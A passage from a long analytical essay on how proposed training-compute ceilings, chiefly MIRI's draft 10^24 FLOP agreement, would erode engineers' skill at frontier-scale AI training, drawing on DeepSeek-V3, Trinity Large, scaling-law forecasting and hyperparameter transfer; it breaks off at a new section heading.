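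Companies could reduce this loss by having new engineers scale up a training run themselves. A team that had only worked at 10^24 FLOP could plan and carry out its first run at 10^25, preferably on unfamiliar chips and without help from those who had done it before. The team would practise preparing for a larger run, launching it with problems unsolved and deciding which anomalies to investigate. This would be less demanding than training GPT-4.5 was, because colleagues would already know the answers.

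Under a ceiling, engineers would also still know that larger runs had been done. Selsam remarked in the recording that doing something becomes much easier once you know that someone else has managed it. The two best-known steps up from about this size are OpenAI's and xAI's. OpenAI took around two years to get from GPT-4's scale to GPT-4.5's, going first on much of the engineering. xAI made a larger step, from Grok-2 to Grok-3, in only six months. After a long ceiling at 10^25 FLOP, engineers returning to 5 × 10^26 would have to scale up fiftyfold. They would have better tools and documents than OpenAI had, but far fewer experienced people to hire than xAI did.

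## A proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted the strictest of the four proposals that name a ceiling. MIRI wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks) until developers can build it safely, which may take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The largest known run used about 500 times as much. The draft also restricts AI research, so engineers could lose practice even with training runs below the ceiling.

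### What the draft limits

The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The post-training limit is aimed at models that already exist when the agreement starts, because the draft counts any further training of them as post-training. A developer who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP must declare the run in advance, hand over the code and data for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Governments must also register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. A new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the system under a council initially made up of the United States and China.

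The draft deals with number formats by counting every operation in full, however coarse the numbers are.

| Limit | Time on 2,048 H100s at 40% utilization | Time on 16 H100s at full speed | Time on 16 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | 3.4 hours | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training banned above this) | 34 hours | 72 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP (all training banned above this) | 14 days | 2 years | 5 years |

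A team with a few thousand chips could therefore reach the ceiling in two weeks, while someone with an unregistered cluster would need years. Scher and colleagues also estimate about two years for 16 H100s, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, which is as fast as 16-bit arithmetic at full utilization. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

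### Why the limits are so low

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably tell what a model can do before training it, and finding out afterward may be too late. They propose limiting compute instead, although they don't know how much is dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that "nobody knows" how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws don't answer this, because they forecast a model's prediction error, which is hard to translate into abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

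MIRI therefore calls its ceiling a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. It compares governments to a driver in fog who knows a cliff is ahead but not how far, and who ought to brake. It also worries that the best existing models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. The agreement would take a year or two to come into force, and the compute needed for a given ability would keep falling in the meantime. A higher limit would make inspection easier, since 100,000 chips are much easier to notice than 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight.

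The reasons for the lower limits are more practical. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so governments could not stop people from using them. Governments could still stop people from changing them a great deal, which is the reason for the limit on post-training. Models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to use that much compute by accident.

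None of this supports 10^24 in particular. If nobody knows where the danger begins, a cautious government could just as well choose 10^23, and a bolder one 10^25. MIRI says it isn't committed to its figures, and the Coalition Technical Body could change them. In an emergency, the body's director could immediately lower a threshold for 30 days, so a team planning a run near the ceiling couldn't be sure it would still be legal when the chips were ready.

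### Are they too low?

Critics of the draft point out that developers have already gone far beyond 10^24 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and MIRI agrees that today's models are not yet dangerous in the sense it cares about. One critic calculated that 16 H100s at 50% utilization would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest known run, and suggested leaving clusters of up to about 64 H100s unmonitored. A member of the MIRI team replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of ceiling. At the same utilization, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year, or in six months with 8-bit arithmetic. Leaving clusters of that size unmonitored would be reasonable under a ceiling near today's frontier, but under MIRI's ceiling it would let people break the rules in secret.

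The absence of a catastrophe at 5 × 10^26 FLOP is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers keep training more capable models with the same compute. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP each. The safety margin between those models and the proposed ceiling is less than 100-fold, and it would shrink further before any agreement came into force.

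Another objection is that safety researchers need capable models to study and to help with their work. The draft would let them keep using existing models, and the Coalition Technical Body could exempt safety evaluations and other work it considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. However, either the United States or China could veto an exemption.

### DeepSeek-V3

The best-documented run near this ceiling trained DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

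6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The run would therefore have used more than three times the compute that MIRI's ceiling allows. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took about 54 days. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the whole training at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and not counting earlier research and experiments. Under the ceiling, DeepSeek would have had to either stop after 17 days and 4.5 trillion tokens or plan a smaller project, such as training a model that uses 20 billion parameters per token on about 8 trillion tokens.

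The cluster was small by frontier standards, but the engineering was complex. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, so each token has to travel to the GPUs that hold the "experts" chosen for it, and the results have to come back. The engineers divided the model's layers into 16 stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. With an ordinary schedule, the GPUs would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

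DeepSeek's answer was a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds small batches of text into both ends of the chain of stages and transfers data for one batch while the GPUs process another. The engineers also wrote their own communication code, which sends each token to at most four servers over the slower network, then over the faster links inside each server to the right GPU. They saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid splitting individual layers across GPUs, a common technique that needs a lot of communication.

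Most of the heavy calculation used 8-bit numbers, which no one had publicly shown to work for a model this large. When an H800 adds up the products of 8-bit numbers, it keeps only about 14 bits of precision. In a test that added 4,096 products at a time, the error reached almost 2%. The engineers therefore moved each partial sum to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They also gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that an extreme value in one block could not distort the others. Before the main run, they trained 8-bit and 16-bit versions of two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. The 8-bit versions' loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions' loss.

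*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of 8-bit training, treats DeepSeek's need for custom code as a sign that earlier 8-bit methods were not good enough to be worth using. It also warns that a new method might work only for the model designs and settings already tested. A team could therefore master DeepSeek's recipe and still have to adapt it for a much larger model.

DeepSeek reports that training was very stable, with no unrecoverable loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's prediction error) and no need to return to an earlier saved copy. The engineers presumably got little practice at rescuing a failing run, but a lot at preparing one to avoid failure.

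Scarce hardware also made the work harder, because a company with faster connections could have used simpler methods at this size. Engineers under a low ceiling might learn some communication techniques that richer laboratories need only for larger clusters, provided that they had limited hardware and a reason to use it well.

### Trinity Large

In early 2026 a much less famous team trained a model closer to the ceiling. The American company Arcee AI built Trinity Large with Prime Intellect, which managed the chips, and DatologyAI, which prepared the data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that the model has 400 billion parameters, uses 13 billion of them per token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. That is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The team used 2,048 B300s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip.

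Trinity Large finished training without a loss spike, but its router became unstable in early attempts. The router is the part of a mixture-of-experts model that decides which experts handle each token. If it sends too many tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and their GPUs sit idle. DeepSeek had corrected this by adjusting each expert's share up or down by a fixed amount after every step. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that fixed adjustments contributed to the instability, because an expert that is almost balanced keeps overshooting.

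Their replacement shrinks the nudge as an expert approaches its proper share, caps its size, and averages over recent steps. An earlier version without the cap balanced the experts quickly but became unstable later in training, which a short test would not have revealed.

The team had trained a smaller model, Trinity Mini, with about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, using nearly the same fixed nudges as DeepSeek. A new problem appeared in Trinity Large, which used seven times as much compute. The extra compute may not have been the cause, since Trinity Large also had twice as many experts per layer and used a smaller share of them for each token. But a published method that had worked for DeepSeek in a larger run did not work here without changes, and somebody had to notice this and work out why.

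The new hardware also caused problems. The B300s had recurring faults, which became rarer as the engineers updated the firmware. Early test versions of PyTorch did not fully support the chips and later ones ran slowly on them, so the engineers tried different versions until they found one that worked well. They also kept spare servers, made restarts faster and set an alarm for when no training step finished within three minutes. A team could practise all of this without exceeding MIRI's ceiling.

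### What such a team would still lack

A team that could train DeepSeek-V3 or Trinity Large would have many of the skills needed for a frontier run, including splitting a very large model across chips. Engineers could still do this under the ceiling because only active parameters count towards the FLOP total. For example, they could train a model with two trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active, on 5.5 trillion tokens without exceeding 10^24 FLOP. That model would be as large as the one in which Meta's engineers found silent data corruption.

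The team would have much less experience of failures. If the chips failed as often as those in Meta's Llama 3 run, a run of 10^24 FLOP would have about 15 failures. A cluster of 2,048 chips would go almost a day between failures, so the engineers could spend several minutes or an hour on each without delaying the run much. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would have thousands of failures, and would need a system that kept most of the cluster working while part of it restarted. The engineers could learn how to build such a system from Meta's papers, but their own runs would not have required them to build one.

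It is harder to judge how well their numerical methods would carry over. DeepSeek found that the rounding errors in its sums grow as models get wider and batches get larger. An engineer can test this without training a large model by multiplying large tables of random numbers on one chip, as DeepSeek did. That test does not show how errors build up over five months of training. DeepSeek also expects its schedule to keep overlapping communication with calculation in larger models, provided the ratio of calculation to communication stays the same. That ratio may change in a cluster spread over several buildings, where data has further to travel.

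A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is still 500 times the ceiling and 150 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's run, and those figures double for a run of 10^27. Growing from 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take a little more than three steps as large as the one from Trinity Mini to Trinity Large. The best-documented jumps at the frontier were about tenfold for OpenAI and fifteenfold for xAI. A team that had worked under this ceiling would probably have to train several intermediate models first, and each could have unexpected problems like Trinity's unstable router. The team would at least be used to this approach, because Arcee built its two smaller models partly to test the methods for the large one.

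### Approved methods only

In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues propose both a FLOP ceiling and a stop to much of the research that produces better algorithms. They reason that if governments limited compute alone, better algorithms would let developers build dangerous models within the limit. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an official list. MIRI says the list would include algorithms from before the agreement, and that inspectors would treat later algorithms as evidence of illegal research.

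The Trinity project shows what this would mean in practice, supposing that the agreement had come into force just before it began.

| What the engineers did | Likely position under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Trained Trinity Mini with 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Legal with approval |
| Trained Trinity Large with 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Illegal unless they cut the run by a quarter |
| Invented a new way to balance the experts | Not on the list, so illegal in a run of this size |
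| Added a new method of mixing documents during the run | Illegal for the same reason |
| Changed to a newer version of PyTorch during the run | Legal if the authorities had approved such changes beforehand |
| Replaced faulty servers and updated firmware | Legal |

The new way of mixing documents was a substantial change. Parts of long documents had been appearing in too many consecutive batches, which made some batches unrepresentative. The engineers developed the new method during training and used it for the last of three phases. Variation in loss from step to step fell by a factor of 2.4, although the data changed at the same time. Under the draft, they could have noticed the problem but would have had to address it with an older method.

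Engineers would therefore still learn to diagnose an unstable run. They would get less practice at inventing new remedies, which a frontier run would require if the known ones failed. They would also find it harder to start a run with problems unsolved and fix them along the way, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. The Coalition Technical Body would approve a set of small changes in advance, and engineers might have to stop and ask permission for any others.

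### Research at any size

The restrictions on research in MIRI's draft apply however little compute the research uses. A researcher who needed no approval for a run of 10^21 FLOP could still break the agreement by using it to develop a much more efficient training method. The draft might therefore do the most harm to skill in choosing and testing algorithms, which a plain ceiling harms least.

How much would remain legal depends on wording that is still vague. *Article VIII* in an earlier version of the draft restricted any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that made AI more capable or efficient, so saving 5% of training time could have counted. The version by Scher and colleagues covers methods that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed. Routine tuning and research for a particular use, such as medical diagnosis,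 would probably be safe under this wording, but an ambitious new training algorithm would not.

The draft also bans teaching and publishing prohibited research. An experienced engineer would presumably be allowed to explain to a new colleague how DeepSeek-V3 was trained, since the method is public and old. It is less clear whether the engineer could teach the colleague to adapt that method for a run 500 times larger. If lawyers advised against it, the knowledge would be harder to pass on before the engineers who have it retired.

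A later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 ways to check that people obey such rules, including AI systems that read all the code at high-risk companies, full-time auditors, and advance registration of research plans. Companies like OpenAI could keep serving their existing models but would have to stop frontier research. Scher informally guesses that total effort on such research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. Part of the remaining effort would be illegal. Small experiments are very hard to detect, so people who ignored the agreement might keep this skill better than people who obeyed it.

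### Chips and post-training

If the ceiling limited only training compute, each new generation of chips would give engineers new faults to solve, as the B300s did for the Trinity team. MIRI's draft also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways of making them. Factories could still replace worn-out chips, but after some years engineers would already know the faults of the hardware they used.

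Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow connections could serve users but not train models. This would stop a company from switching 100,000 chips from serving users to a seven-hour training run, which is one of the few ways to practise on a very large cluster under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

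The limit on post-training would have been mild in 2024. DeepSeek used only 5,000 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3. If the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining, that was about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to need approval. DeepSeek also used 119,000 GPU-hours to train the model to handle longer texts, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP on the same assumption. That training would have been illegal if inspectors had classed it as post-training.

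Large-scale reinforcement learning has grown much larger since then, and most of it would probably have to stop. Companies could still take a frontier model from before the agreement and train it a little further, which would give their engineers practice at loading and splitting the largest models. But 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization would use up the permitted 10^23 FLOP in 42 minutes. Article IV of the draft limits each post-training run but has no rule for adding runs together, so a company might try to do one after another, though a competent inspector would surely object.

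### Who would train at the ceiling?

MIRI's draft would leave companies with little commercial reason to do even the training it permits. People could keep using models from before the agreement, many of them trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. A new general-purpose model, limited to 10^24 FLOP and old algorithms, would be worse than those at most tasks. Companies would still want models with up-to-date knowledge, but training an old model further would usually be cheaper than training a new one. They might train new models for special purposes, which would preserve some engineering practice, mostly on smaller models.

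A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so a government could easily pay for several a year to keep a team in practice. Scher and colleagues may have a reason to want such practice, because they suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once there is, among other things, an internationally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. That project would need people who can train very large models, perhaps decades after anyone last did so. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers today, and quote the head of one Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute for a frontier model.

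The draft would have governments interview such researchers and track where they work. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. A similar programme could employ AI engineers to train models below the ceiling. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, and each might suspect the other country of practising for larger runs.

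## Ceilings of 10^23 FLOP and below

The largest known training run used 5,000 times as much compute as a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would allow, and 50 million times as much as a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP would. None of the four proposals starts at or below 10^23 FLOP for all training, but if a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP were lowered by a factor of 2.5 a year to offset better algorithms, it would reach 10^23 after two and a half years and 10^21 after seven and a half.

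Under a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP or below, engineers would have only small runs to learn from. They might lose less skill than this suggests, because the leading companies already do most of their experiments in small runs and apply the results to large ones. How much skill engineers would keep depends on how well those results carry over.

### What it has cost to invent new methods

Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, studied how much compute people have needed to develop better training methods. His paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in each series. He chose these two models because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail.

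For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, then added up the results. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight P100 chips, which together are less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The largest total was 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, for a way of training models to predict several tokens at once.

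Barnett then counted how many of the 36 would have fitted under various limits. A limit at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

| Limit (FLOP) | Innovations developed with less than this in total | Largest model at 20 tokens per parameter | Time for one run on eight H100s at 40% utilization |
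|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 of 36 | 29 billion parameters | 1 year |
| 10^22 | 24 | 9 billion | 36 days |
| 10^21 | 18 | 3 billion | 3.6 days |
| 10^20 | 14 | 900 million | 9 hours |
| 10^19 | 11 | 300 million | 52 minutes |

Twenty tokens per parameter is a common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. Barnett's counts of innovations are probably too low for a ceiling on single runs, because he adds up the compute of all of a paper's experiments. He was considering a budget for each researcher or company, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. Under a per-run ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, researchers might have achieved some of the seven more compute-intensive innovations with several smaller runs.

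The compute used to develop new methods rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed almost none. The speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A budget of 10^23 FLOP would have been enough for four-fifths of the innovations on Barnett's list, but it would be only a tenth of the projected 2028 median.

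It isn't clear that research has to use more compute. Researchers tend to use the chips they have, and Barnett expects that under a limit they would plan smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. They might also work on different problems, preferring methods that help small models.

### FLOP ceilings and hardware ceilings

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation. ZeRO, for example, divides the numbers that training keeps in memory among many chips, so each chip no longer needs a full copy. The finished model should be mathematically the same as before, so engineers don't have to complete a training run to test the method. They can run a few steps, check that the results agree, and measure the speed.

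These methods need many chips because their purpose is to coordinate them. Seven of the nine innovations used hardware as fast as about 5 to 480 H100s. A hardware ceiling could have stopped much of this work, even though a FLOP ceiling would hardly have affected it.

Barnett's table gives the hardware for 23 innovations. Nine used more than the equivalent of eight H100s, and eight of those nine are ways of spreading an unchanged calculation over many chips. A budget of 10^21 FLOP rules out 18 innovations, but only two of them are ways of spreading a calculation. Most of the rest are changes to a model's design, data or training that researchers had to test by training models. Only three innovations are known to exceed both limits, though a few of those without hardware figures might too.

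The same division applies to practice. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. The company trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each step processed about 50 million tokens and took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Under a ceiling of 10^21 FLOP, engineers with enough chips could run a model like Beam for about 140 of roughly 470,000 steps, which is enough to learn how to split the model across chips and find where chips sit idle. Under a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP, they could run only one step.

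With a hardware ceiling of eight H100s and no FLOP ceiling, a researcher could train a three-billion-parameter model every four days for years. But the chips would usually fit in one server, so the researcher would never have to coordinate multiple servers. *Post-training*, an essay by a practitioner, describes the craft of fitting a model into scarce memory and says that "almost none of it transfers upward" to large-scale work. That is one person's opinion about post-training, but a strict hardware ceiling would make this craft a much bigger part of every engineer's job.

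MIRI's 16-chip registration rule would be milder, because larger clusters would stay legal.

### First publication and proof at scale

Barnett counts only the compute used for an innovation's first publication and warns that confirming it at scale may take much more. One example among his 36 innovations is DeepSeek's method for keeping the experts in a mixture-of-experts model equally busy, which took 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP to develop. It worked in DeepSeek-V3, but Arcee had to change it for Trinity Large. Reflection AI also found that the balance between experts could become unstable in large models, particularly late in training. Its engineers suspected that fixed adjustments did harm once the experts had stabilized, so they kept the adjustments constant only for the first part of training and then shrank them to zero. By the end, the busiest expert had only about 4% more work than average. DeepSeek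 could have developed the method under a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP, but Arcee and Reflection AI found its weaknesses in runs of more than 10^24 FLOP.

The study also leaves out unpublished failed experiments, the earlier research behind each paper, the secret methods of closed companies, and all of post-training. Barnett's figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute that people used, but not on what they needed, since a more careful team might have managed with less. The choice of innovations is also slightly skewed, because developers like to cite their own work. Five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

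The most important limitation is that Barnett measures invention, not retained skill. The inventors he studied worked in a field where other people were doing large training runs and publishing the results. The study gives good reason to think that research on algorithms could continue under a low ceiling, but no evidence about whether the same people could still operate 100,000 chips after not doing so for ten years.

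### Predicting a large run from small ones

To apply small-run results to a large run, engineers train a series of models of increasing size and fit a scaling law:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. The engineers estimate E, A and α from their runs. Under this law, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the reducible part of the loss by the same factor.

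Suppose runs of 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP reach losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34 (invented numbers). The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, which is 0.8 times as much. If the pattern continues forever, the total fall from the first run will be 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 1.00, so E is 1.70. A run of 10^23 FLOP is four tenfold steps above the first one:

predicted loss = 1.70 + 1.00 × 0.8^4 ≈ 2.11

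Suppose bad luck had raised the third result by just 0.01, to 2.35. Each improvement would then seem to be 0.75 times the one before, and the estimate of E would be 1.90.

| Run (FLOP) | Loss if the third run reaches 2.34 | Loss if the third run reaches 2.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 (measured) | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10^20 (measured) | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10^21 (measured) | 2.34 | 2.35 |
| 10^23 (predicted) | 2.11 | 2.15 |
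| 5 × 10^26 (predicted) | 1.88 | 1.99 |

An error of 0.01 grows to 0.11 at the size of a frontier run. The first curve reaches a loss of 1.99 at only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the two forecasts differ by more than a hundredfold in compute.

Real engineers use many more runs and can do much better than this. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the open project's models, reports a forecast that the team registered before training. It predicted the final loss of a 10^23 FLOP run to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) used runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP, which a ceiling of 10^19 would allow. The resulting law predicted the loss of five models to within 1%, the largest with 113 times as much compute. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026)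 cites an accurate forecast for a 67-billion-parameter language model, based on models trained with 1,000 times less compute.

From a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, a 300-fold extrapolation reaches 3 × 10^25 and a thousandfold one reaches 10^26, both short of today's largest runs. From 10^19, even a thousandfold extrapolation reaches only 10^22. Extrapolating further is risky. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same law to several independent samples of 128 runs per size. The curves agreed near the measured sizes but spread apart beyond them, mainly because the estimates of E varied so much. The paper advises comparing methods close to the sizes tested.

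König and colleagues add that only a larger run can show whether a law fitted to small runs holds at larger scale. Engineers under a ceiling could still practise forecasting by using runs of 3 × 10^20 FLOP to predict the results of a legal 10^23 FLOP run, as Marin did. They would get better at fitting curves, but nobody could check their forecasts for frontier runs.

### Carrying the settings upward

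Engineers who forecast a large run assume that it will have good settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of tokens in each step). The best values change with model size, and a frontier run is too expensive to repeat dozens of times to find them.

Widening a model alters the size of each update relative to the parameters it adjusts, which is one reason the best learning rate changes. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains how maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this. Engineers rescale the model's random starting values and reduce the learning rate of its hidden layers in proportion to the increase in width, which keeps the relative size of the updates about the same. If the best learning rate for a model with a width of 256 is 0.01, the hidden layers of a model with a width of 8,192, which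 is 32 times as wide, should use about 0.0003.

Yang and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2021, tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the results for one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. According to *σTransfer* (2026), the search took about 7% as much compute as one pretraining run. Scaling up the 29-billion-parameter model that fits under a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP by the same ratio would give one with almost five trillion parameters, so the number of parameters alone should not be a great obstacle.

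The length of the run may be a bigger problem. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that μP works mainly in the early part of training, and that engineers must adjust other settings to keep it working for longer. The theory behind μP implies that the best settings stop changing as models get wider, but *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) points out that it does not predict how quickly this happens. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) traces most of μP's benefit to one change, a different learning rate for the layer that turns tokens into numbers.

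Reflection AI took a different route and fitted a formula to the best settings of its smaller models:

best peak learning rate ∝ (active parameters)^(−α) × (tokens)^(−0.32) × (batch size)^0.5

The best learning rate roughly halves when training on ten times as many tokens, and doubles when the batch size quadruples. Marin corrects for training length with an exponent of 0.3, which gives almost the same adjustment. Engineers could keep refining such rules under any ceiling in this range, though with fewer sizes to fit them to.

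Small models need more careful tuning than large ones. Lourie and colleagues found that only 8% of random settings came close to the best result for models with four million parameters, compared with 28% for models with 134 million. They could not find a reliable scaling law with four or 16 attempts per size, but they found a rough one with 64 and an accurate one with 256. Even 256 attempts take little compute at the smallest size, since one run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 65,536 runs of a four-million-parameter one. Their largest model had 268 million parameters, which takes about 9 × 10^18 FLOP to train at 20 tokens per parameter. People limited to 10^19 FLOP could therefore become very good at tuning, perhaps better than frontier engineers need to be.

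As a test, Lourie and colleagues re-examined whether transformers should normalise the numbers before or after each layer's main calculation. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". They reached the same answer with models of up to 134 million parameters, partly because the other design was harder to tune at every size. But they already knew the answer, and one of their two ways of extrapolating the results eventually favoured the wrong design. They used judgement to choose between the two extrapolations, which might be harder for engineers without experience of larger runs.

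### Gains that grow with size

Davidson used invented numbers to show how small experiments can undervalue a method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured a real case. The researchers started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations on small models and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

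Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, using models with at most 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for 2023, gives a factor of 352. On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain to this change of design and to a better balance between parameters and data. They conclude that limits on compute could stop researchers from discovering such methods as well as benefiting from them.

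This and Barnett's finding that the transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP to invent can both be right, because the transformer was already better in small runs and became much better in large ones. A researcher under a low ceiling would have adopted it, and could have seen its advantage grow by testing several sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did with tiny models. They also found that the main changes to the transformer since 2017 help about equally at every size they tried, which suggests that small experiments can identify such improvements.

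The methods at risk are those that do nothing for small models, or make them worse. Reflection AI disregards any change in efficiency below 5%, because random differences between runs can be that large. Its engineers would ignore a method that saved 3% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP, even if it would save half at 10^25. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because developers have little reason to pay for a large test of a method that failed a small one.

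The factor of 352 is itself a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve and that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

### Small-scale predictions that failed

The best-known failure concerns the balance between parameters and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who had followed Kaplan's rule had trained their models on too little text. Lourie and colleagues report that later researchers traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and how long to warm up the learning rate. According to Barnett, the experiments behind Hoffmann's rule took about 10^23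 FLOP in total.

Optimizers, the procedures for updating the parameters at each step, have produced more confusing results. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW, the usual choice. The fastest, including Muon, trained models with 100 million parameters up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. By the usual formula, the longest run at the larger size took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Anyone who extended the trend would have expected Muon to offer no advantage in a frontier run.

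Yet *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models whose developers adopted Muon. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a modified version of Muon was still 20% to 30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and also beat it at eight billion. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that most of the apparent benefit of another change to Muon came from a poorly tuned baseline. The small benefit that remained grew with model size, but this was tested at only three sizes, all very small. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), models trained with Muon were better for fine-tuning at first, but models trained with AdamW overtook them as pretraining data increased.

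A team limited to small runs would find it hard to choose between these optimizers. The wrong choice would probably waste 10% to 30% of the compute in a large run, which is a significant loss but a much smaller problem than a failed run.

Research on training data seems to carry over least well to larger models. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tested how often to repeat a limited set of text. Repeating it 36 times gave a lower loss than 24 times for a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 was clearly better for a model with 80 million. Lourie and colleagues accept that their approach works only if the data stay fixed.

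Reflection AI partly solves this problem by shrinking its datasets along with its models, so that a small model sees each text about as often as the large one will. But to do this, its engineers had to know what the final run would look like, and a team with no final run planned would have to guess.

### Faults that small models hide

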